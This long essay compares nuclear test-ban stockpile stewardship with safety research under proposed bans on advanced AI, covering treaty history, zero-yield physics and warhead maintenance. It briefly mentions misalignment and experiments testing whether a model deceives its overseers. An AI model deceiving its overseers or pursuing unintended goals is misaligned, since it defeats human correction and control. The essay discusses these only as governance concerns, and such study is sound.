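# Stockpile stewardship under the nuclear test ban as a model for permitted AI safety research

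## The test ban, the work it permits, and the question for AI

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions for any purpose. It does not forbid nuclear weapons or research on them, so states that own warheads may keep studying and repairing them as long as nothing they do amounts to a nuclear explosion. The United States has maintained its arsenal this way since it stopped explosive testing in 1992.

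Some AI researchers want governments to ban the most advanced AI, or to deter one another from building it, until somebody knows how to make it safe. But making AI safe requires research on AI, and some of that research looks to outsiders much like the work a ban would prohibit. The negotiators of the nuclear test ban faced a similar problem. They banned nuclear explosions but allowed most of the related science, and this approach may be useful for AI.

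### What the treaty forbids

Article I sets out the basic obligations. In the official text published by Justice Canada, each party promises never to conduct a "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and must prevent anyone else from doing so in places it governs or controls. Each party also agrees not to cause, encourage or take part in any such explosion.

Most of this wording comes from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which outlawed explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, a US government commentary on the newer treaty, explains that the phrase "or any other nuclear explosion" rules out an exception for peaceful explosions, which would have been a loophole because any nuclear explosion can teach a state something of military use. China argued for such an exception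 through much of the negotiation but settled for a clause that allows a later conference to reconsider the matter by consensus.

Understanding what the ban permits requires some physics. Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, when a neutron strikes it. Each fission releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which may split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Whether the reaction grows depends on the average number of further fissions each one causes, written *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and the material is subcritical. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power reactor. If *k* is above 1, the material is supercritical, and the reaction grows by a factor of *k* in each generation. A generation in a bomb lasts around ten billionths of a second. With *k* at 2, a single fission therefore grows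 into enough fissions to use up roughly a kilogram of plutonium in about 80 generations, or less than a millionth of a second. The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, given as the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. That kilogram yields about 18 kilotons, nearly all of it in the last few generations. A reaction that stopped 30 generations earlier would release about a billionth as much energy, equal to less than 20 grams of TNT, even though it had been supercritical throughout.

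The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion", which could in principle be very small. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) all take the term to cover any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Work that stays short of that point is lawful. According to the US commentary, the ban covers only explosions, and some lawful experiments may release nuclear energy. On the American reading, states may also design, build and rebuild warheads, and prepare for a test. Negotiators rejected a proposal to forbid preparations because they thought it unnecessary, too hard to define and too costly to verify. The United States also wanted to keep its ability to resume testing if it ever left the treaty.

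The US stockpile stewardship programme has used this freedom since 1993 to keep warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosions. It relies on computer simulation and laboratory work, including subcritical experiments, which use high explosive to compress plutonium or uranium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

### The treaty at thirty

Diplomats negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. It has still not entered into force. It can do so only 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, so any one of them can hold it up. The annex covers the states that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time of the negotiations.

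By the autumn of 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, Tonga being the latest. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026), though it did not withdraw its signature. *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2023) attributes the revocation to the war in Ukraine and the accompanying quarrel with Washington. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, when approval needed two thirds (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025).

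States have nevertheless behaved largely as if the ban were law. Robert Floyd, head of the treaty's organisation, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that the world had seen more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 and fewer than 12 in the past three decades. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in 2017. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, James Lindsay describes the treaty as in "a sort of limbo", with a working monitoring system but no binding force.

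That limbo has become less comfortable. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. His energy secretary quickly said that no such tests were planned, and none had followed by late September 2026. This is a caution for anyone who wants to borrow from the test ban. A habit of restraint has lasted thirty years among states that could each have abandoned it, but nobody has yet tried the full treaty, including its on-site inspections, which begin only when it enters into force.

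### Two plans for holding back advanced AI

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a deterrence regime that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might undo nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully, so they would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to put their survival in imminent danger.

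Rival states could carry out the threat because frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, the supply chain for its chips is fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone endorses it, so they want to bring some order to it through agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and, in time, verification. MAIM's name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as nuclear deterrence does.

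The clearest red line in the scheme is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human involvement. Beyond that, Hendrycks and Khoja defend a measure of vagueness. They point out that American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and that no rival seems willing to test the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Wildeford makes much the same complaint in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Vagueness may well deter a state that is racing for dominance, but it would also deter a laboratory that wanted to do safety research and could not find out whether its work was allowed.

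Other researchers would rather have a treaty. The fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from MIRI staff. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, chiefly by limiting the computation used to train a model. Scher and colleagues worry most about misalignment, the possibility that an AI pursues goals its makers never intended. An AI's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, which are set by training rather than written by developers, and nobody can tell from those weights how the system will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have solved this problem, which could take decades. They also think the halt must be international, because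 if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

This plan also allows the use of force. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, states could, as a last resort, take targeted cyber or military action against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Under either plan, then, a government might attack a data centre because of what it believed was happening inside.

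### What happens to safety research

Both plans aim to gain time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off a dangerous project "for some years", until states can build something more stable, and MIRI's summary mentions breathing room for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which compares deterrence with an open race, counts the extra time to work on key technical problems as an advantage of deterrence, though it treats the risk of escalation as a serious drawback and expects any such regime to be temporary. But if the ban also stops safety research, the halt will bring alignment no closer to being solved. Governments could then prolong the halt indefinitely or end it and face the risk they had originally feared.

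Allowing the research has its own danger, because a rival that cannot tell it from prohibited work, and believes its survival is at stake, has reason to sabotage it pre-emptively. Suppose that a laboratory trains a large model to test whether it will deceive its overseers, or sets several thousand AI agents to work on alignment. Satellite images would show the same buildings and heat as at any other large AI project. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors inside the buildings might not be able to tell the difference either. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful for designing weapons, and agents that study alignment today could improve their successors tomorrow if someone changed their instructions.

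Each plan therefore raises the question of whether to include a safety exemption, a rule that protects defined AI safety research from a ban or from sabotage. The MIRI draft would let its technical body authorise some training runs for narrow safety purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja do not set out an exemption, but the talks on red lines they recommend would be an obvious place to negotiate one.

### The comparison at its strongest

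The United States, Russia and China have good reason to distrust one another's weapons laboratories, but for thirty years they have let those laboratories keep working on the understanding that one physical event, a nuclear explosion, will not take place in them. Nobody has to judge whether a scientist's purpose is innocent, because the rule concerns what the neutrons do. The permission was deliberate. President Clinton announced in August 1995, during the negotiations, that American warhead research would continue, and according to the US commentary all the other parties understood this. Those responsible for the research also judge that it has been enough to make testing unnecessary. In 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of US warheads, said that there were "no technical reasons" to test.

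An AI agreement might follow the same pattern. It would name an event that no state may bring about, such as the training of a system beyond a certain level, and leave open the research that cannot bring it about. Rivals would have no grounds to sabotage work below the line, and researchers could use the time that the ban had bought. For this to succeed, the agreement would need four things:

- A definable line. Nuclear physics supplies one, since a chain reaction either grows or dies out. AI has no known equivalent. Scher and colleagues propose limits on computation while conceding that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.
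- Useful work below the line. American warhead scientists had the results of 1,054 explosive tests to draw on when testing stopped, and their task was to keep existing designs in order. Safety researchers would have to learn about systems that nobody had yet built, by studying weaker ones.
- A way to check. Seismic stations can pick up most nuclear explosions from far away. Large training runs need chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to conceal, but better algorithms can get the same ability out of less computation, so a run that kept to the limit might still produce what the limit was there to prevent.
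- A reason for each side to accept. The nuclear powers all had arsenals already, and a ban took none of them away. Daley warns that a race which might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint, least of all to the state in front.

These requirements conflict. A very low limit gives a wide margin of safety, but it leaves less room for research and makes violations harder to detect. The test ban already has this problem. Kimball accepts that its monitoring system could miss explosions of very low yield. A higher limit would allow more research and make violations easier to detect, but it would bring lawful work closer to what everyone fears.

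### Earlier work on the comparison

Nobody appears to have published this comparison in full. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the failed 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and missile treaties. Those closest to this subject include one on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals and another on how inspectors might tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. The review does not discuss warhead research under the test ban as a model for safety research under an AI ban.

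Writers on AI who discuss the test ban have mostly focused on verification. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) includes four test-ban treaties in its study of how states monitor nuclear agreements and what AI treaties could learn from them. Daley begins with the failed talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, and then discusses monitoring large training runs. An earlier version of the MIRI treaty text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, comes closest to using the test ban as a model for permitted safety research. It would permit special exceptions for safety evaluations, and its notes mention the 1963 test ban among the precedents, but it does not connect the two.

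The comparison therefore has to be built from treaty practice and AI proposals, and it may fail at any of the four points. Hatz argues that such a failure can still be useful, because it can teach us why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

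## What "zero yield" means and how it was agreed

A test can meet the zero-yield standard and still release nuclear energy. Some nuclei in plutonium split spontaneously, and when high explosive compresses the metal, each of these fissions becomes more likely to cause others. The standard forbids only a self-sustaining chain reaction. Whether one occurs depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes.

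### Below and above one

Suppose that *k* is 0.95 and a single nucleus splits. On average that fission causes 0.95 further fissions, which cause 0.95 × 0.95 (about 0.90) in the next generation, and so on, with each generation a little smaller than the one before. The total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

which comes to 20 fissions when *k* is 0.95, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Such chains can be long, but they all die out. A billion starting fissions with *k* at 0.95 would lead to 20 billion in all and release roughly 0.6 joules, about the energy it takes to lift an egg by a metre.

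When *k* exceeds 1, the sum has no limit. The number of fissions grows until the material flies apart, which lets more neutrons escape without hitting a nucleus and brings *k* back below 1. In a real experiment, *k* changes as the explosive compresses the metal and then scatters it. Whether the experiment meets the zero-yield standard depends on whether *k* ever exceeds 1.

"Zero yield" restricts the kind of reaction, not the amount of energy it releases. A supercritical reaction that starts with one fission at *k* = 1.1 and stops after 100 generations produces about 150,000 fissions. A subcritical reaction that starts with a billion fissions at *k* = 0.99 produces 100 billion. The standard forbids the first and permits the second, even though the second releases over 600,000 times as much energy. Both amounts are tiny, and a weapons laboratory would have little use for a supercritical test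 that stopped so early, but the example shows that even a very precise measurement of energy could not enforce the standard.

### From subcritical experiments to full tests

Subcritical experiments, which laboratories now use in place of nuclear tests, never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Hydronuclear tests go slightly further. They become supercritical for an instant but release very little nuclear energy by the standards of a weapon. The upper limit on that energy is a matter of convention. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, put it at the equivalent of 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at 0.1 tons in 2002, some 55 times higher. Diplomats in the 1990s used the word "hydronuclear" even more loosely. Fissioning only about a tenth of a milligram of plutonium releases as much energy as 4 pounds of TNT, which is some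 12 million times the energy in the egg example.

The Academy's study divides the rest of the scale by yield and lists what a state could learn in each range. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) reprints the results. With a hydronuclear test, a state with long testing experience could check that a warhead would not explode by accident, or confirm the design of a simple fission weapon with a yield of around 10 tons. With tests between 10 tons and one or two kilotons, it could do some of the development of a thermonuclear weapon, in which a fission explosion sets off fusion. It would need yields above 20 kilotons to develop and fully test the full range of new thermonuclear designs. States with less experience would learn less from the smallest tests and would find even the safety checks difficult.

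So a test slightly above the line at *k* = 1 is worth little more to a weapons designer than one slightly below it, and the most valuable tests are thousands or millions of times larger than the smallest forbidden ones. If the only aim had been to stop new thermonuclear weapons, the negotiators could have chosen a limit of some tons or even some hundreds of tons, and for more than a year the nuclear powers tried to set such a limit.

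### The limits the nuclear powers wanted

When the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating in January 1994, all five nuclear powers spoke of a comprehensive ban, but they also met privately to discuss what they called "activities not prohibited". *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a former Greenpeace campaigner who followed the talks in Geneva, gives the fullest account. The United States wanted to allow nuclear yields of up to 1.8 kg of TNT equivalent. American officials took this figure from their safety rule for warheads, which requires a less than one-in-a-million chance that an accident would produce a larger nuclear yield. They regarded the figure as a margin of error rather than a threshold, and called it zero.

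The others wanted more, as the table shows.

| State | Small-test limit it wanted | When it accepted zero |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | 11 August 1995 |
| Britain | 40–50 kg | 14 September 1995 |
| Russia | 10 tons | October 1995 (Yeltsin), May 1996 (formally) |
| France | 100–300 tons | 10 August 1995 |
| China | No official figure; perhaps several hundred tons | March 1996 |

France's upper figure was more than 160,000 times the American one. ACRONYM's 1995 report *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* attributes the differences among the powers' figures to technology, because the others lacked the equipment and techniques that let American scientists learn from very small tests. Its figures match those in Johnson's book, but this is weak confirmation because Johnson did the Geneva reporting for ACRONYM, a consortium of British campaign and research groups. The governments never discussed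 the figures openly at the conference. The evidence that Washington was considering thresholds is better, since Defense Secretary William Perry said in June 1995 that the options ran from zero to "even several hundred tons".

China refused to propose a numerical yield limit and instead called for a ban on any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy". This sounded stricter than its rivals' proposals, but China also wanted a separate right to set off peaceful nuclear explosions. ACRONYM judged that China mainly wanted to block a limit of a few kilograms, which China thought only the United States could exploit. France and Britain also asked to be allowed occasional larger tests of warhead safety, which France thought might take place every five or ten years. Russia, China and the United States opposed this because nobody could verify that a state was not using such a test to improve its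 designs. France and Britain withdrew the idea on 6 April 1995.

A low yield limit was therefore a real possibility. President Clinton had at first considered a treaty of limited duration that allowed low-yield tests, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Johnson believes that in mid-1994 many delegations from states without nuclear weapons would have tolerated hydronuclear tests in return for a quick treaty. They wanted the test ban agreed before April 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were to decide whether to extend that treaty, because they expected to lose their leverage afterwards. France, Britain and China preferred to go slowly, and the opportunity passed.

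### How zero won

In March 1995 Australia proposed the wording that became Article I. According to ACRONYM, delegates thought at the time that it was broad enough to allow very small tests. By that autumn they understood almost identical wording to forbid such tests.

Much of the change came from anger at the nuclear powers. On 11 May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, after the nuclear powers had promised "utmost restraint" in testing. China set off a nuclear explosion four days later. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests in the Pacific, and news emerged that the Pentagon wanted the test ban treaty to allow explosions of up to 500 tons. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Department of Energy opposed the Pentagon's plan. In Geneva, the non-aligned states declared that any permitted yield would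 defeat the test ban's purpose. According to Johnson, many delegations felt that if the nuclear powers wanted a threshold, they would have to negotiate it among themselves.

The argument about verification had also reversed. In 1994 supporters of small tests had argued that there was little sense in banning them because very low yields were hard to detect. From January 1995 opponents used the same fact to argue for a ban. They said that preparations for a hydronuclear test can look much like preparations for a larger one, so a state allowed to conduct hydronuclear tests could disguise a larger test, and every ambiguous event would start a dispute about compliance. Banning hydronuclear tests removes one innocent explanation for activity at a test site, although subcritical experiments still provide another, and a violation just above *k* = 1 remains just as hard to detect.

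Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had meanwhile asked JASON how useful small nuclear tests were. Its report, made public on 4 August 1995, found that explosions below a kiloton would be of only marginal use for keeping the existing stockpile safe and reliable. Kimball, in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019), quotes its reasoning that keeping a hydronuclear test's yield under 4 pounds requires changing the warhead so drastically that the test reveals little about how the real one performs. JASON thought such a test could at best confirm that a warhead would not produce a nuclear yield if its explosive went off accidentally at one point. The finding concerned the American arsenal, which had far more test data behind it than any other, and did not show that Russia or China could maintain their arsenals equally well without such tests.

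France, facing boycotts of its wine and demonstrations in several countries, was the first to commit. It told the conference on 10 August that it would accept the Australian text and a "truly comprehensive prohibition". The day before, a radio interviewer had asked a foreign ministry spokesman whether this excluded hydronuclear tests, and he had answered "zero". On 11 August Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban", subject to conditions that included money for stockpile stewardship and a right to withdraw if a vital warhead could no longer be certified without testing. Johnson gives protesters much of the credit, while French diplomats have claimed it for France. The JASON report probably mattered most inside Washington, where it gave the Energy Department a technical argument to use against the Pentagon.

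Britain had no test site of its own and depended on the one in Nevada, so it followed in September. Russia was furious. In October, Clinton announced with President Yeltsin beside him that both supported zero, but Russia did not confirm this in Geneva until 14 May 1996. Its ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, then surprised his colleagues by saying that Russia had always opposed thresholds. China had accepted zero by the end of March, though it continued to press for peaceful nuclear explosions to be allowed.

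Zero was the only limit that did not favour some country's technology. A limit of 1.8 kg would have suited the United States but been almost useless to France, and a limit of 300 tons would have let France do work that the non-nuclear states wanted to stop. The five powers' failure to agree on a limit above zero helped produce a rule that none of them had originally proposed in that form.

### Why there is no definition

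The treaty nevertheless leaves "nuclear explosion" undefined. According to Johnson, France, Russia, Britain and the United States avoided a definition in 1994 to keep enough ambiguity for low-yield tests. After they accepted zero yield, leaving the term undefined let them adopt the Australian text on a shared understanding, without reopening a technical argument that might have lasted for months.

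India did propose a definition in June 1995, adapted from one written by physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. It would have outlawed any release of nuclear energy caused by bringing together or compressing fissile or fusion material. Read literally, this would have banned subcritical experiments too, since a billion fissions at *k* = 0.95 release some energy. ACRONYM reported at the time that the definition would prohibit peaceful nuclear explosions and was unclear about laser fusion, in which powerful lasers compress a pellet of fuel. Johnson later wrote in a book that it would have permitted peaceful explosions and banned laser fusion. A close observer's conflicting readings of one short paragraph support the fear of some diplomats that a definition would cause trouble.

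A definition based on *k* would also have needed care, because *k* can exceed 1 in events that nobody considers nuclear explosions. It rises slightly above 1 in a power reactor whenever the operators increase the output, and some research reactors produce brief supercritical bursts on purpose. A workable definition would have to specify the device and the circumstances as well as the reaction, which might reveal something about weapons.

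The United States wrote down its own understanding of the ban in place of a definition. When Clinton submitted the treaty for approval on 22 September 1997, he enclosed a State Department analysis of each article (U.S. Senate, *Senate Treaty Document 105-28*, 1997), which is the US commentary that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Under the heading "Activities Not Affected By The Treaty", it lists computer modelling, experiments with pulsed reactors and pulsed-power machines, laser fusion and similar work, research on the properties of explosives and fissile materials, and hydrodynamic experiments, in which explosives make solid metal flow like a liquid. The last category includes subcritical experiments with plutonium or uranium. Hydronuclear tests are not on the list. Other governments can see from the list what the United States intends to do, but they did not negotiate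 it and it does not bind them.

The wording that officials now use came later. A 2019 State Department report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains zero yield as a ban on "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". This is more exact than anything in the treaty, and the word "test" keeps ordinary reactors outside the ban. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) attributes this definition to the treaty's negotiators. The negotiators may well have meant it, but the Commission's evidence is a set of American fact sheets, and the State Department has called the rule "the U.S. zero-yield standard" when judging other countries by it.

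### Whether Russia and China accepted the same rule

In 2009 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel of twelve, was divided over whether the Senate should approve the treaty. Its Republican appointees believed that Russia did not share the American view of what the treaty banned. They warned that, without an agreed definition, American understanding of the weapons that small tests can help develop would fall further behind. The Democratic appointees did not endorse that argument, but all twelve members agreed that the United States should seek clarification because there seemed to be "some ambiguity and confusion". According to the Congressional Research Service, a National Academies report has also suggested that Russia and China may consider hydronuclear tests lawful.

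Supporters of the treaty reply by citing the negotiating record, and the Arms Control Association bases its reading of Article I on that record. Kimball, who directs the association and campaigns for the treaty, has assembled most of the evidence. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate under oath in October 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had committed to banning hydronuclear experiments. He raised the question of whether Russia had agreed and answered it with "a categorical 'yes'". Russian officials said the same when their parliament considered ratification in 2000. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said in March 1996 that the treaty would ban weapon test explosions "without any threshold". In 2009 President Medvedev said that under the ban Russia could use only computer simulations to check its weapons. In 2017 a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei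 Ryabkov, co-wrote an article saying that the treaty prohibited explosions "whatever the yield".

The State Department published a collection of such statements in 2011. A reply in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, objected that the treaty itself does not define what it bans, which the department admitted in its own fact sheets. This is true, but it doesn't settle the question, because international law allows the negotiating history to settle the meaning of an ambiguous text. However, the five powers did much of their negotiating on this point in private, so outsiders depend on what the participants later said.

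Some of those statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a government can reject every threshold and still maintain that a hydronuclear test is too small, or too well contained, to be an explosion. Governments did something close to this during the negotiations. In 1994 the United States insisted that the treaty "should not be a threshold treaty" while counting a yield of 1.8 kg as zero. Eric Arnett, who reviewed that year's talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that all the participants agreed on a ban without a yield threshold but had not settled whether to allow hydronuclear experiments. Sha's and Ryabkov's words fit the American reading, but also a looser one. Medvedev's remark cannot have been a precise statement of the law, since Russia also conducts subcritical experiments.

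The statements that mention hydronuclear tests by name are much stronger evidence. For Russia, these are Ledogar's testimony and what Russian officials told their own parliament. The latter is harder to dismiss because the officials had no need to please Washington there. The case for China relies more on Ledogar. China first proposed banning any weapon test that released nuclear energy, which would clearly have covered hydronuclear tests. It dropped that wording in 1996 because everyone by then seemed to agree that the Australian text meant zero. The evidence favours a shared understanding when the treaty was signed, more clearly for Russia than for China. It cannot show that either government still holds to that understanding, or that its weapons scientists apply it as the Americans do.

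The uncertainty has practical consequences because the United States now accuses Russia of supercritical experiments and China of an explosive test (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). A government accused of supercritical experiments can deny conducting them, or it can say that it has complied with the treaty without saying what it thinks the treaty prohibits. Kimball thinks governments don't need to renegotiate the definition and should simply repeat their earlier statements. The new statements would help more if they said that hydronuclear tests are illegal, since another promise of "no threshold" would not resolve the uncertainty.

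### A number or a kind of event

In the earlier Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons. The French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2026) describes this step as completing the 1963 test ban. The 1974 treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had negotiated new protocols.

A limit in kilotons can be applied without defining a nuclear explosion. Both sides know what 150 kilotons means, and a 300-kiloton test is a violation regardless of what negotiators said in Geneva. But the yield must be measured, usually from seismic waves whose strength also depends on the surrounding rock, so a test near the limit can look lawful to one side and unlawful to the other. The 150-kiloton threshold doesn't mark any physical change in the explosion. It is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima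 bomb, and both countries could go on developing weapons below it.

The 1996 treaty replaced the numerical limit with a ban on nuclear explosions. This ended the dispute over how much testing to allow. It also made inspection simpler in principle, because instruments beside an experiment can count neutrons and show whether a chain reaction sustained itself. But distant seismometers cannot show this for the smallest tests, and the ban works only if governments agree on what counts as a nuclear explosion. The limits on training compute that Scher and colleagues propose for AI are numerical, like the older limits on nuclear tests.

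## How warheads are maintained without explosions

Before 1992, American scientists who had doubts about a warhead could test one by exploding it beneath the Nevada desert. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025) quotes Joseph Martz, an engineer who started at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the 1980s, as calling this "the world's biggest shortcut". Testing let designers see whether a weapon worked without having to understand every detail of how it did so.

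Since then the laboratories have had to use experiments on parts of a warhead to infer how the whole would perform. They take warheads apart, test the materials, implode plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, heat specks of fusion fuel to the temperatures of a nuclear explosion, and combine the results in computer simulations. None of this directly demonstrates that a warhead would explode as designed, so confidence in the warhead depends on how consistent the evidence is.

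A modern warhead has two stages. In the primary, high explosive crushes a hollow plutonium shell, called the pit, until it becomes supercritical. Deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, then fuse inside the pit and release neutrons that cause much more fission, a process called boosting. Radiation from the primary compresses and ignites the secondary, which usually supplies most of the yield. Engineers can no longer set off these two nuclear stages, but they can still test the electronics, batteries and detonators around them as often as they like, and they fly warheads without their nuclear material on real missiles.

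### Taking warheads apart

Every year the military sends some warheads back to the Pantex Plant in Texas, where technicians take them apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of ageing. The programme calls this surveillance. Technicians can inspect only a sample. If a fault affected one in ten warheads of a given type, examining 22 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). If the fault affected one in a hundred, the chance would be only about 20%. Surveillance is therefore more likely to catch ageing, which tends to affect all warheads of the same type and age, than rare manufacturing faults.

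Inspectors can measure a crack but cannot tell from its length whether the warhead would fail. When they find something unexpected, the laboratories open a "significant finding investigation" and use experiments and simulations to work out whether it matters.

Some ageing is easy to deal with. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so a warhead loses 5 to 6% of its supply each year, and the military regularly swaps the old gas containers for fresh ones. Pits are much harder to replace. The United States made them in quantity at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado until 1989, and Los Alamos made only 31 for the stockpile between 2007 and 2011 (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). Nearly all the pits in the stockpile are therefore at least 37 years old.

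Plutonium damages itself as it ages. When a nucleus of plutonium-239 decays, it shoots out a helium nucleus and recoils, and the two nuclei knock a couple of thousand neighbouring atoms out of place. About 0.14% of the nuclei decay in 50 years, which displaces the average atom several times. Most of the displaced atoms soon settle back into the crystal, but the helium stays and can collect in tiny bubbles. These changes might alter the metal's density or strength, and so the way it compresses.

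Scientists study how plutonium will age by mixing in isotopes that decay faster. *Plutonium Pit Aging* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes samples that approximate the effects of 150 years or more. Plutonium-238 decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239, so a sample containing 5% of it would accumulate damage roughly 15 times as fast as pure plutonium-239. But the metal also repairs some of its damage over time, and an artificially aged sample has had much less time to do so. Scientists therefore have to compare these samples with naturally aged metal from real pits, but no pits have yet reached the ages that interest them most.

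### Imploding metal

Measurements on a still piece of metal reveal little about how it behaves when an explosive crushes it in a few millionths of a second, so the laboratories conduct hydrodynamic tests, in which they implode a mock primary with a substitute metal in place of plutonium. At the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT) at Los Alamos, two X-ray machines at right angles photograph the implosion to show whether the shell stays symmetrical and how dense it becomes. This is a good way to check a new batch of explosive or a redesigned detonator, because those parts are real. The tests cannot show how plutonium itself would respond, because no other metal melts, flows and changes crystal structure in quite the same way, and the substitute does not fission as the plutonium in a real pit would.

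Subcritical experiments fill part of this gap by using real plutonium. The United States conducts them about 300 metres underground at the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE) in Nevada. The Nevada National Security Sites, which runs the site, says this is the only place in the country where scientists can do such work with as much plutonium as a weapon might contain. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2024) counted 34 experiments up to May 2024 and reported that all met the zero-yield standard. The laboratories planned more for 2025 and 2026, and Los Alamos has scheduled its own as far ahead as 2032.

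The site's history makes it hard to tell subcritical work from nuclear testing by looking at the buildings. Workers drilled the original shaft in the 1960s for a nuclear test that never took place, and scientists set off a full nuclear explosion called Ledoux in a tunnel there in 1990. After testing stopped, a former test director, Ron Cosimi, suggested a new use for the site. In the earliest experiments, crews mined a small chamber for each shot and filled it with grout afterwards. They now fire the explosive inside a steel vessel, which contains the plutonium, and then seal the used vessel permanently in a side tunnel. They can reuse the room and instruments, but preparing and carrying out one experiment can still take more than five years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chronology of a subcrit* (2025).

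The current X-ray machine, Cygnus, takes sharp pictures of the moving metal but cannot clearly image the inside of the dense plutonium near the end of an implosion. In a real weapon, the chain reaction would take off at this point, so uncertainty here matters most. NNSA is building two more instruments to study this stage.

| Instrument | What it measures | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | Movement, density and symmetry of imploding plutonium | In use since 2003 |
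| ZEUS | How close the plutonium comes to a self-sustaining chain reaction | Delayed by 9–12 months |
| Scorpius | A series of X-ray images from the last part of an implosion | Underground space due in November 2029; operation expected in the early 2030s |

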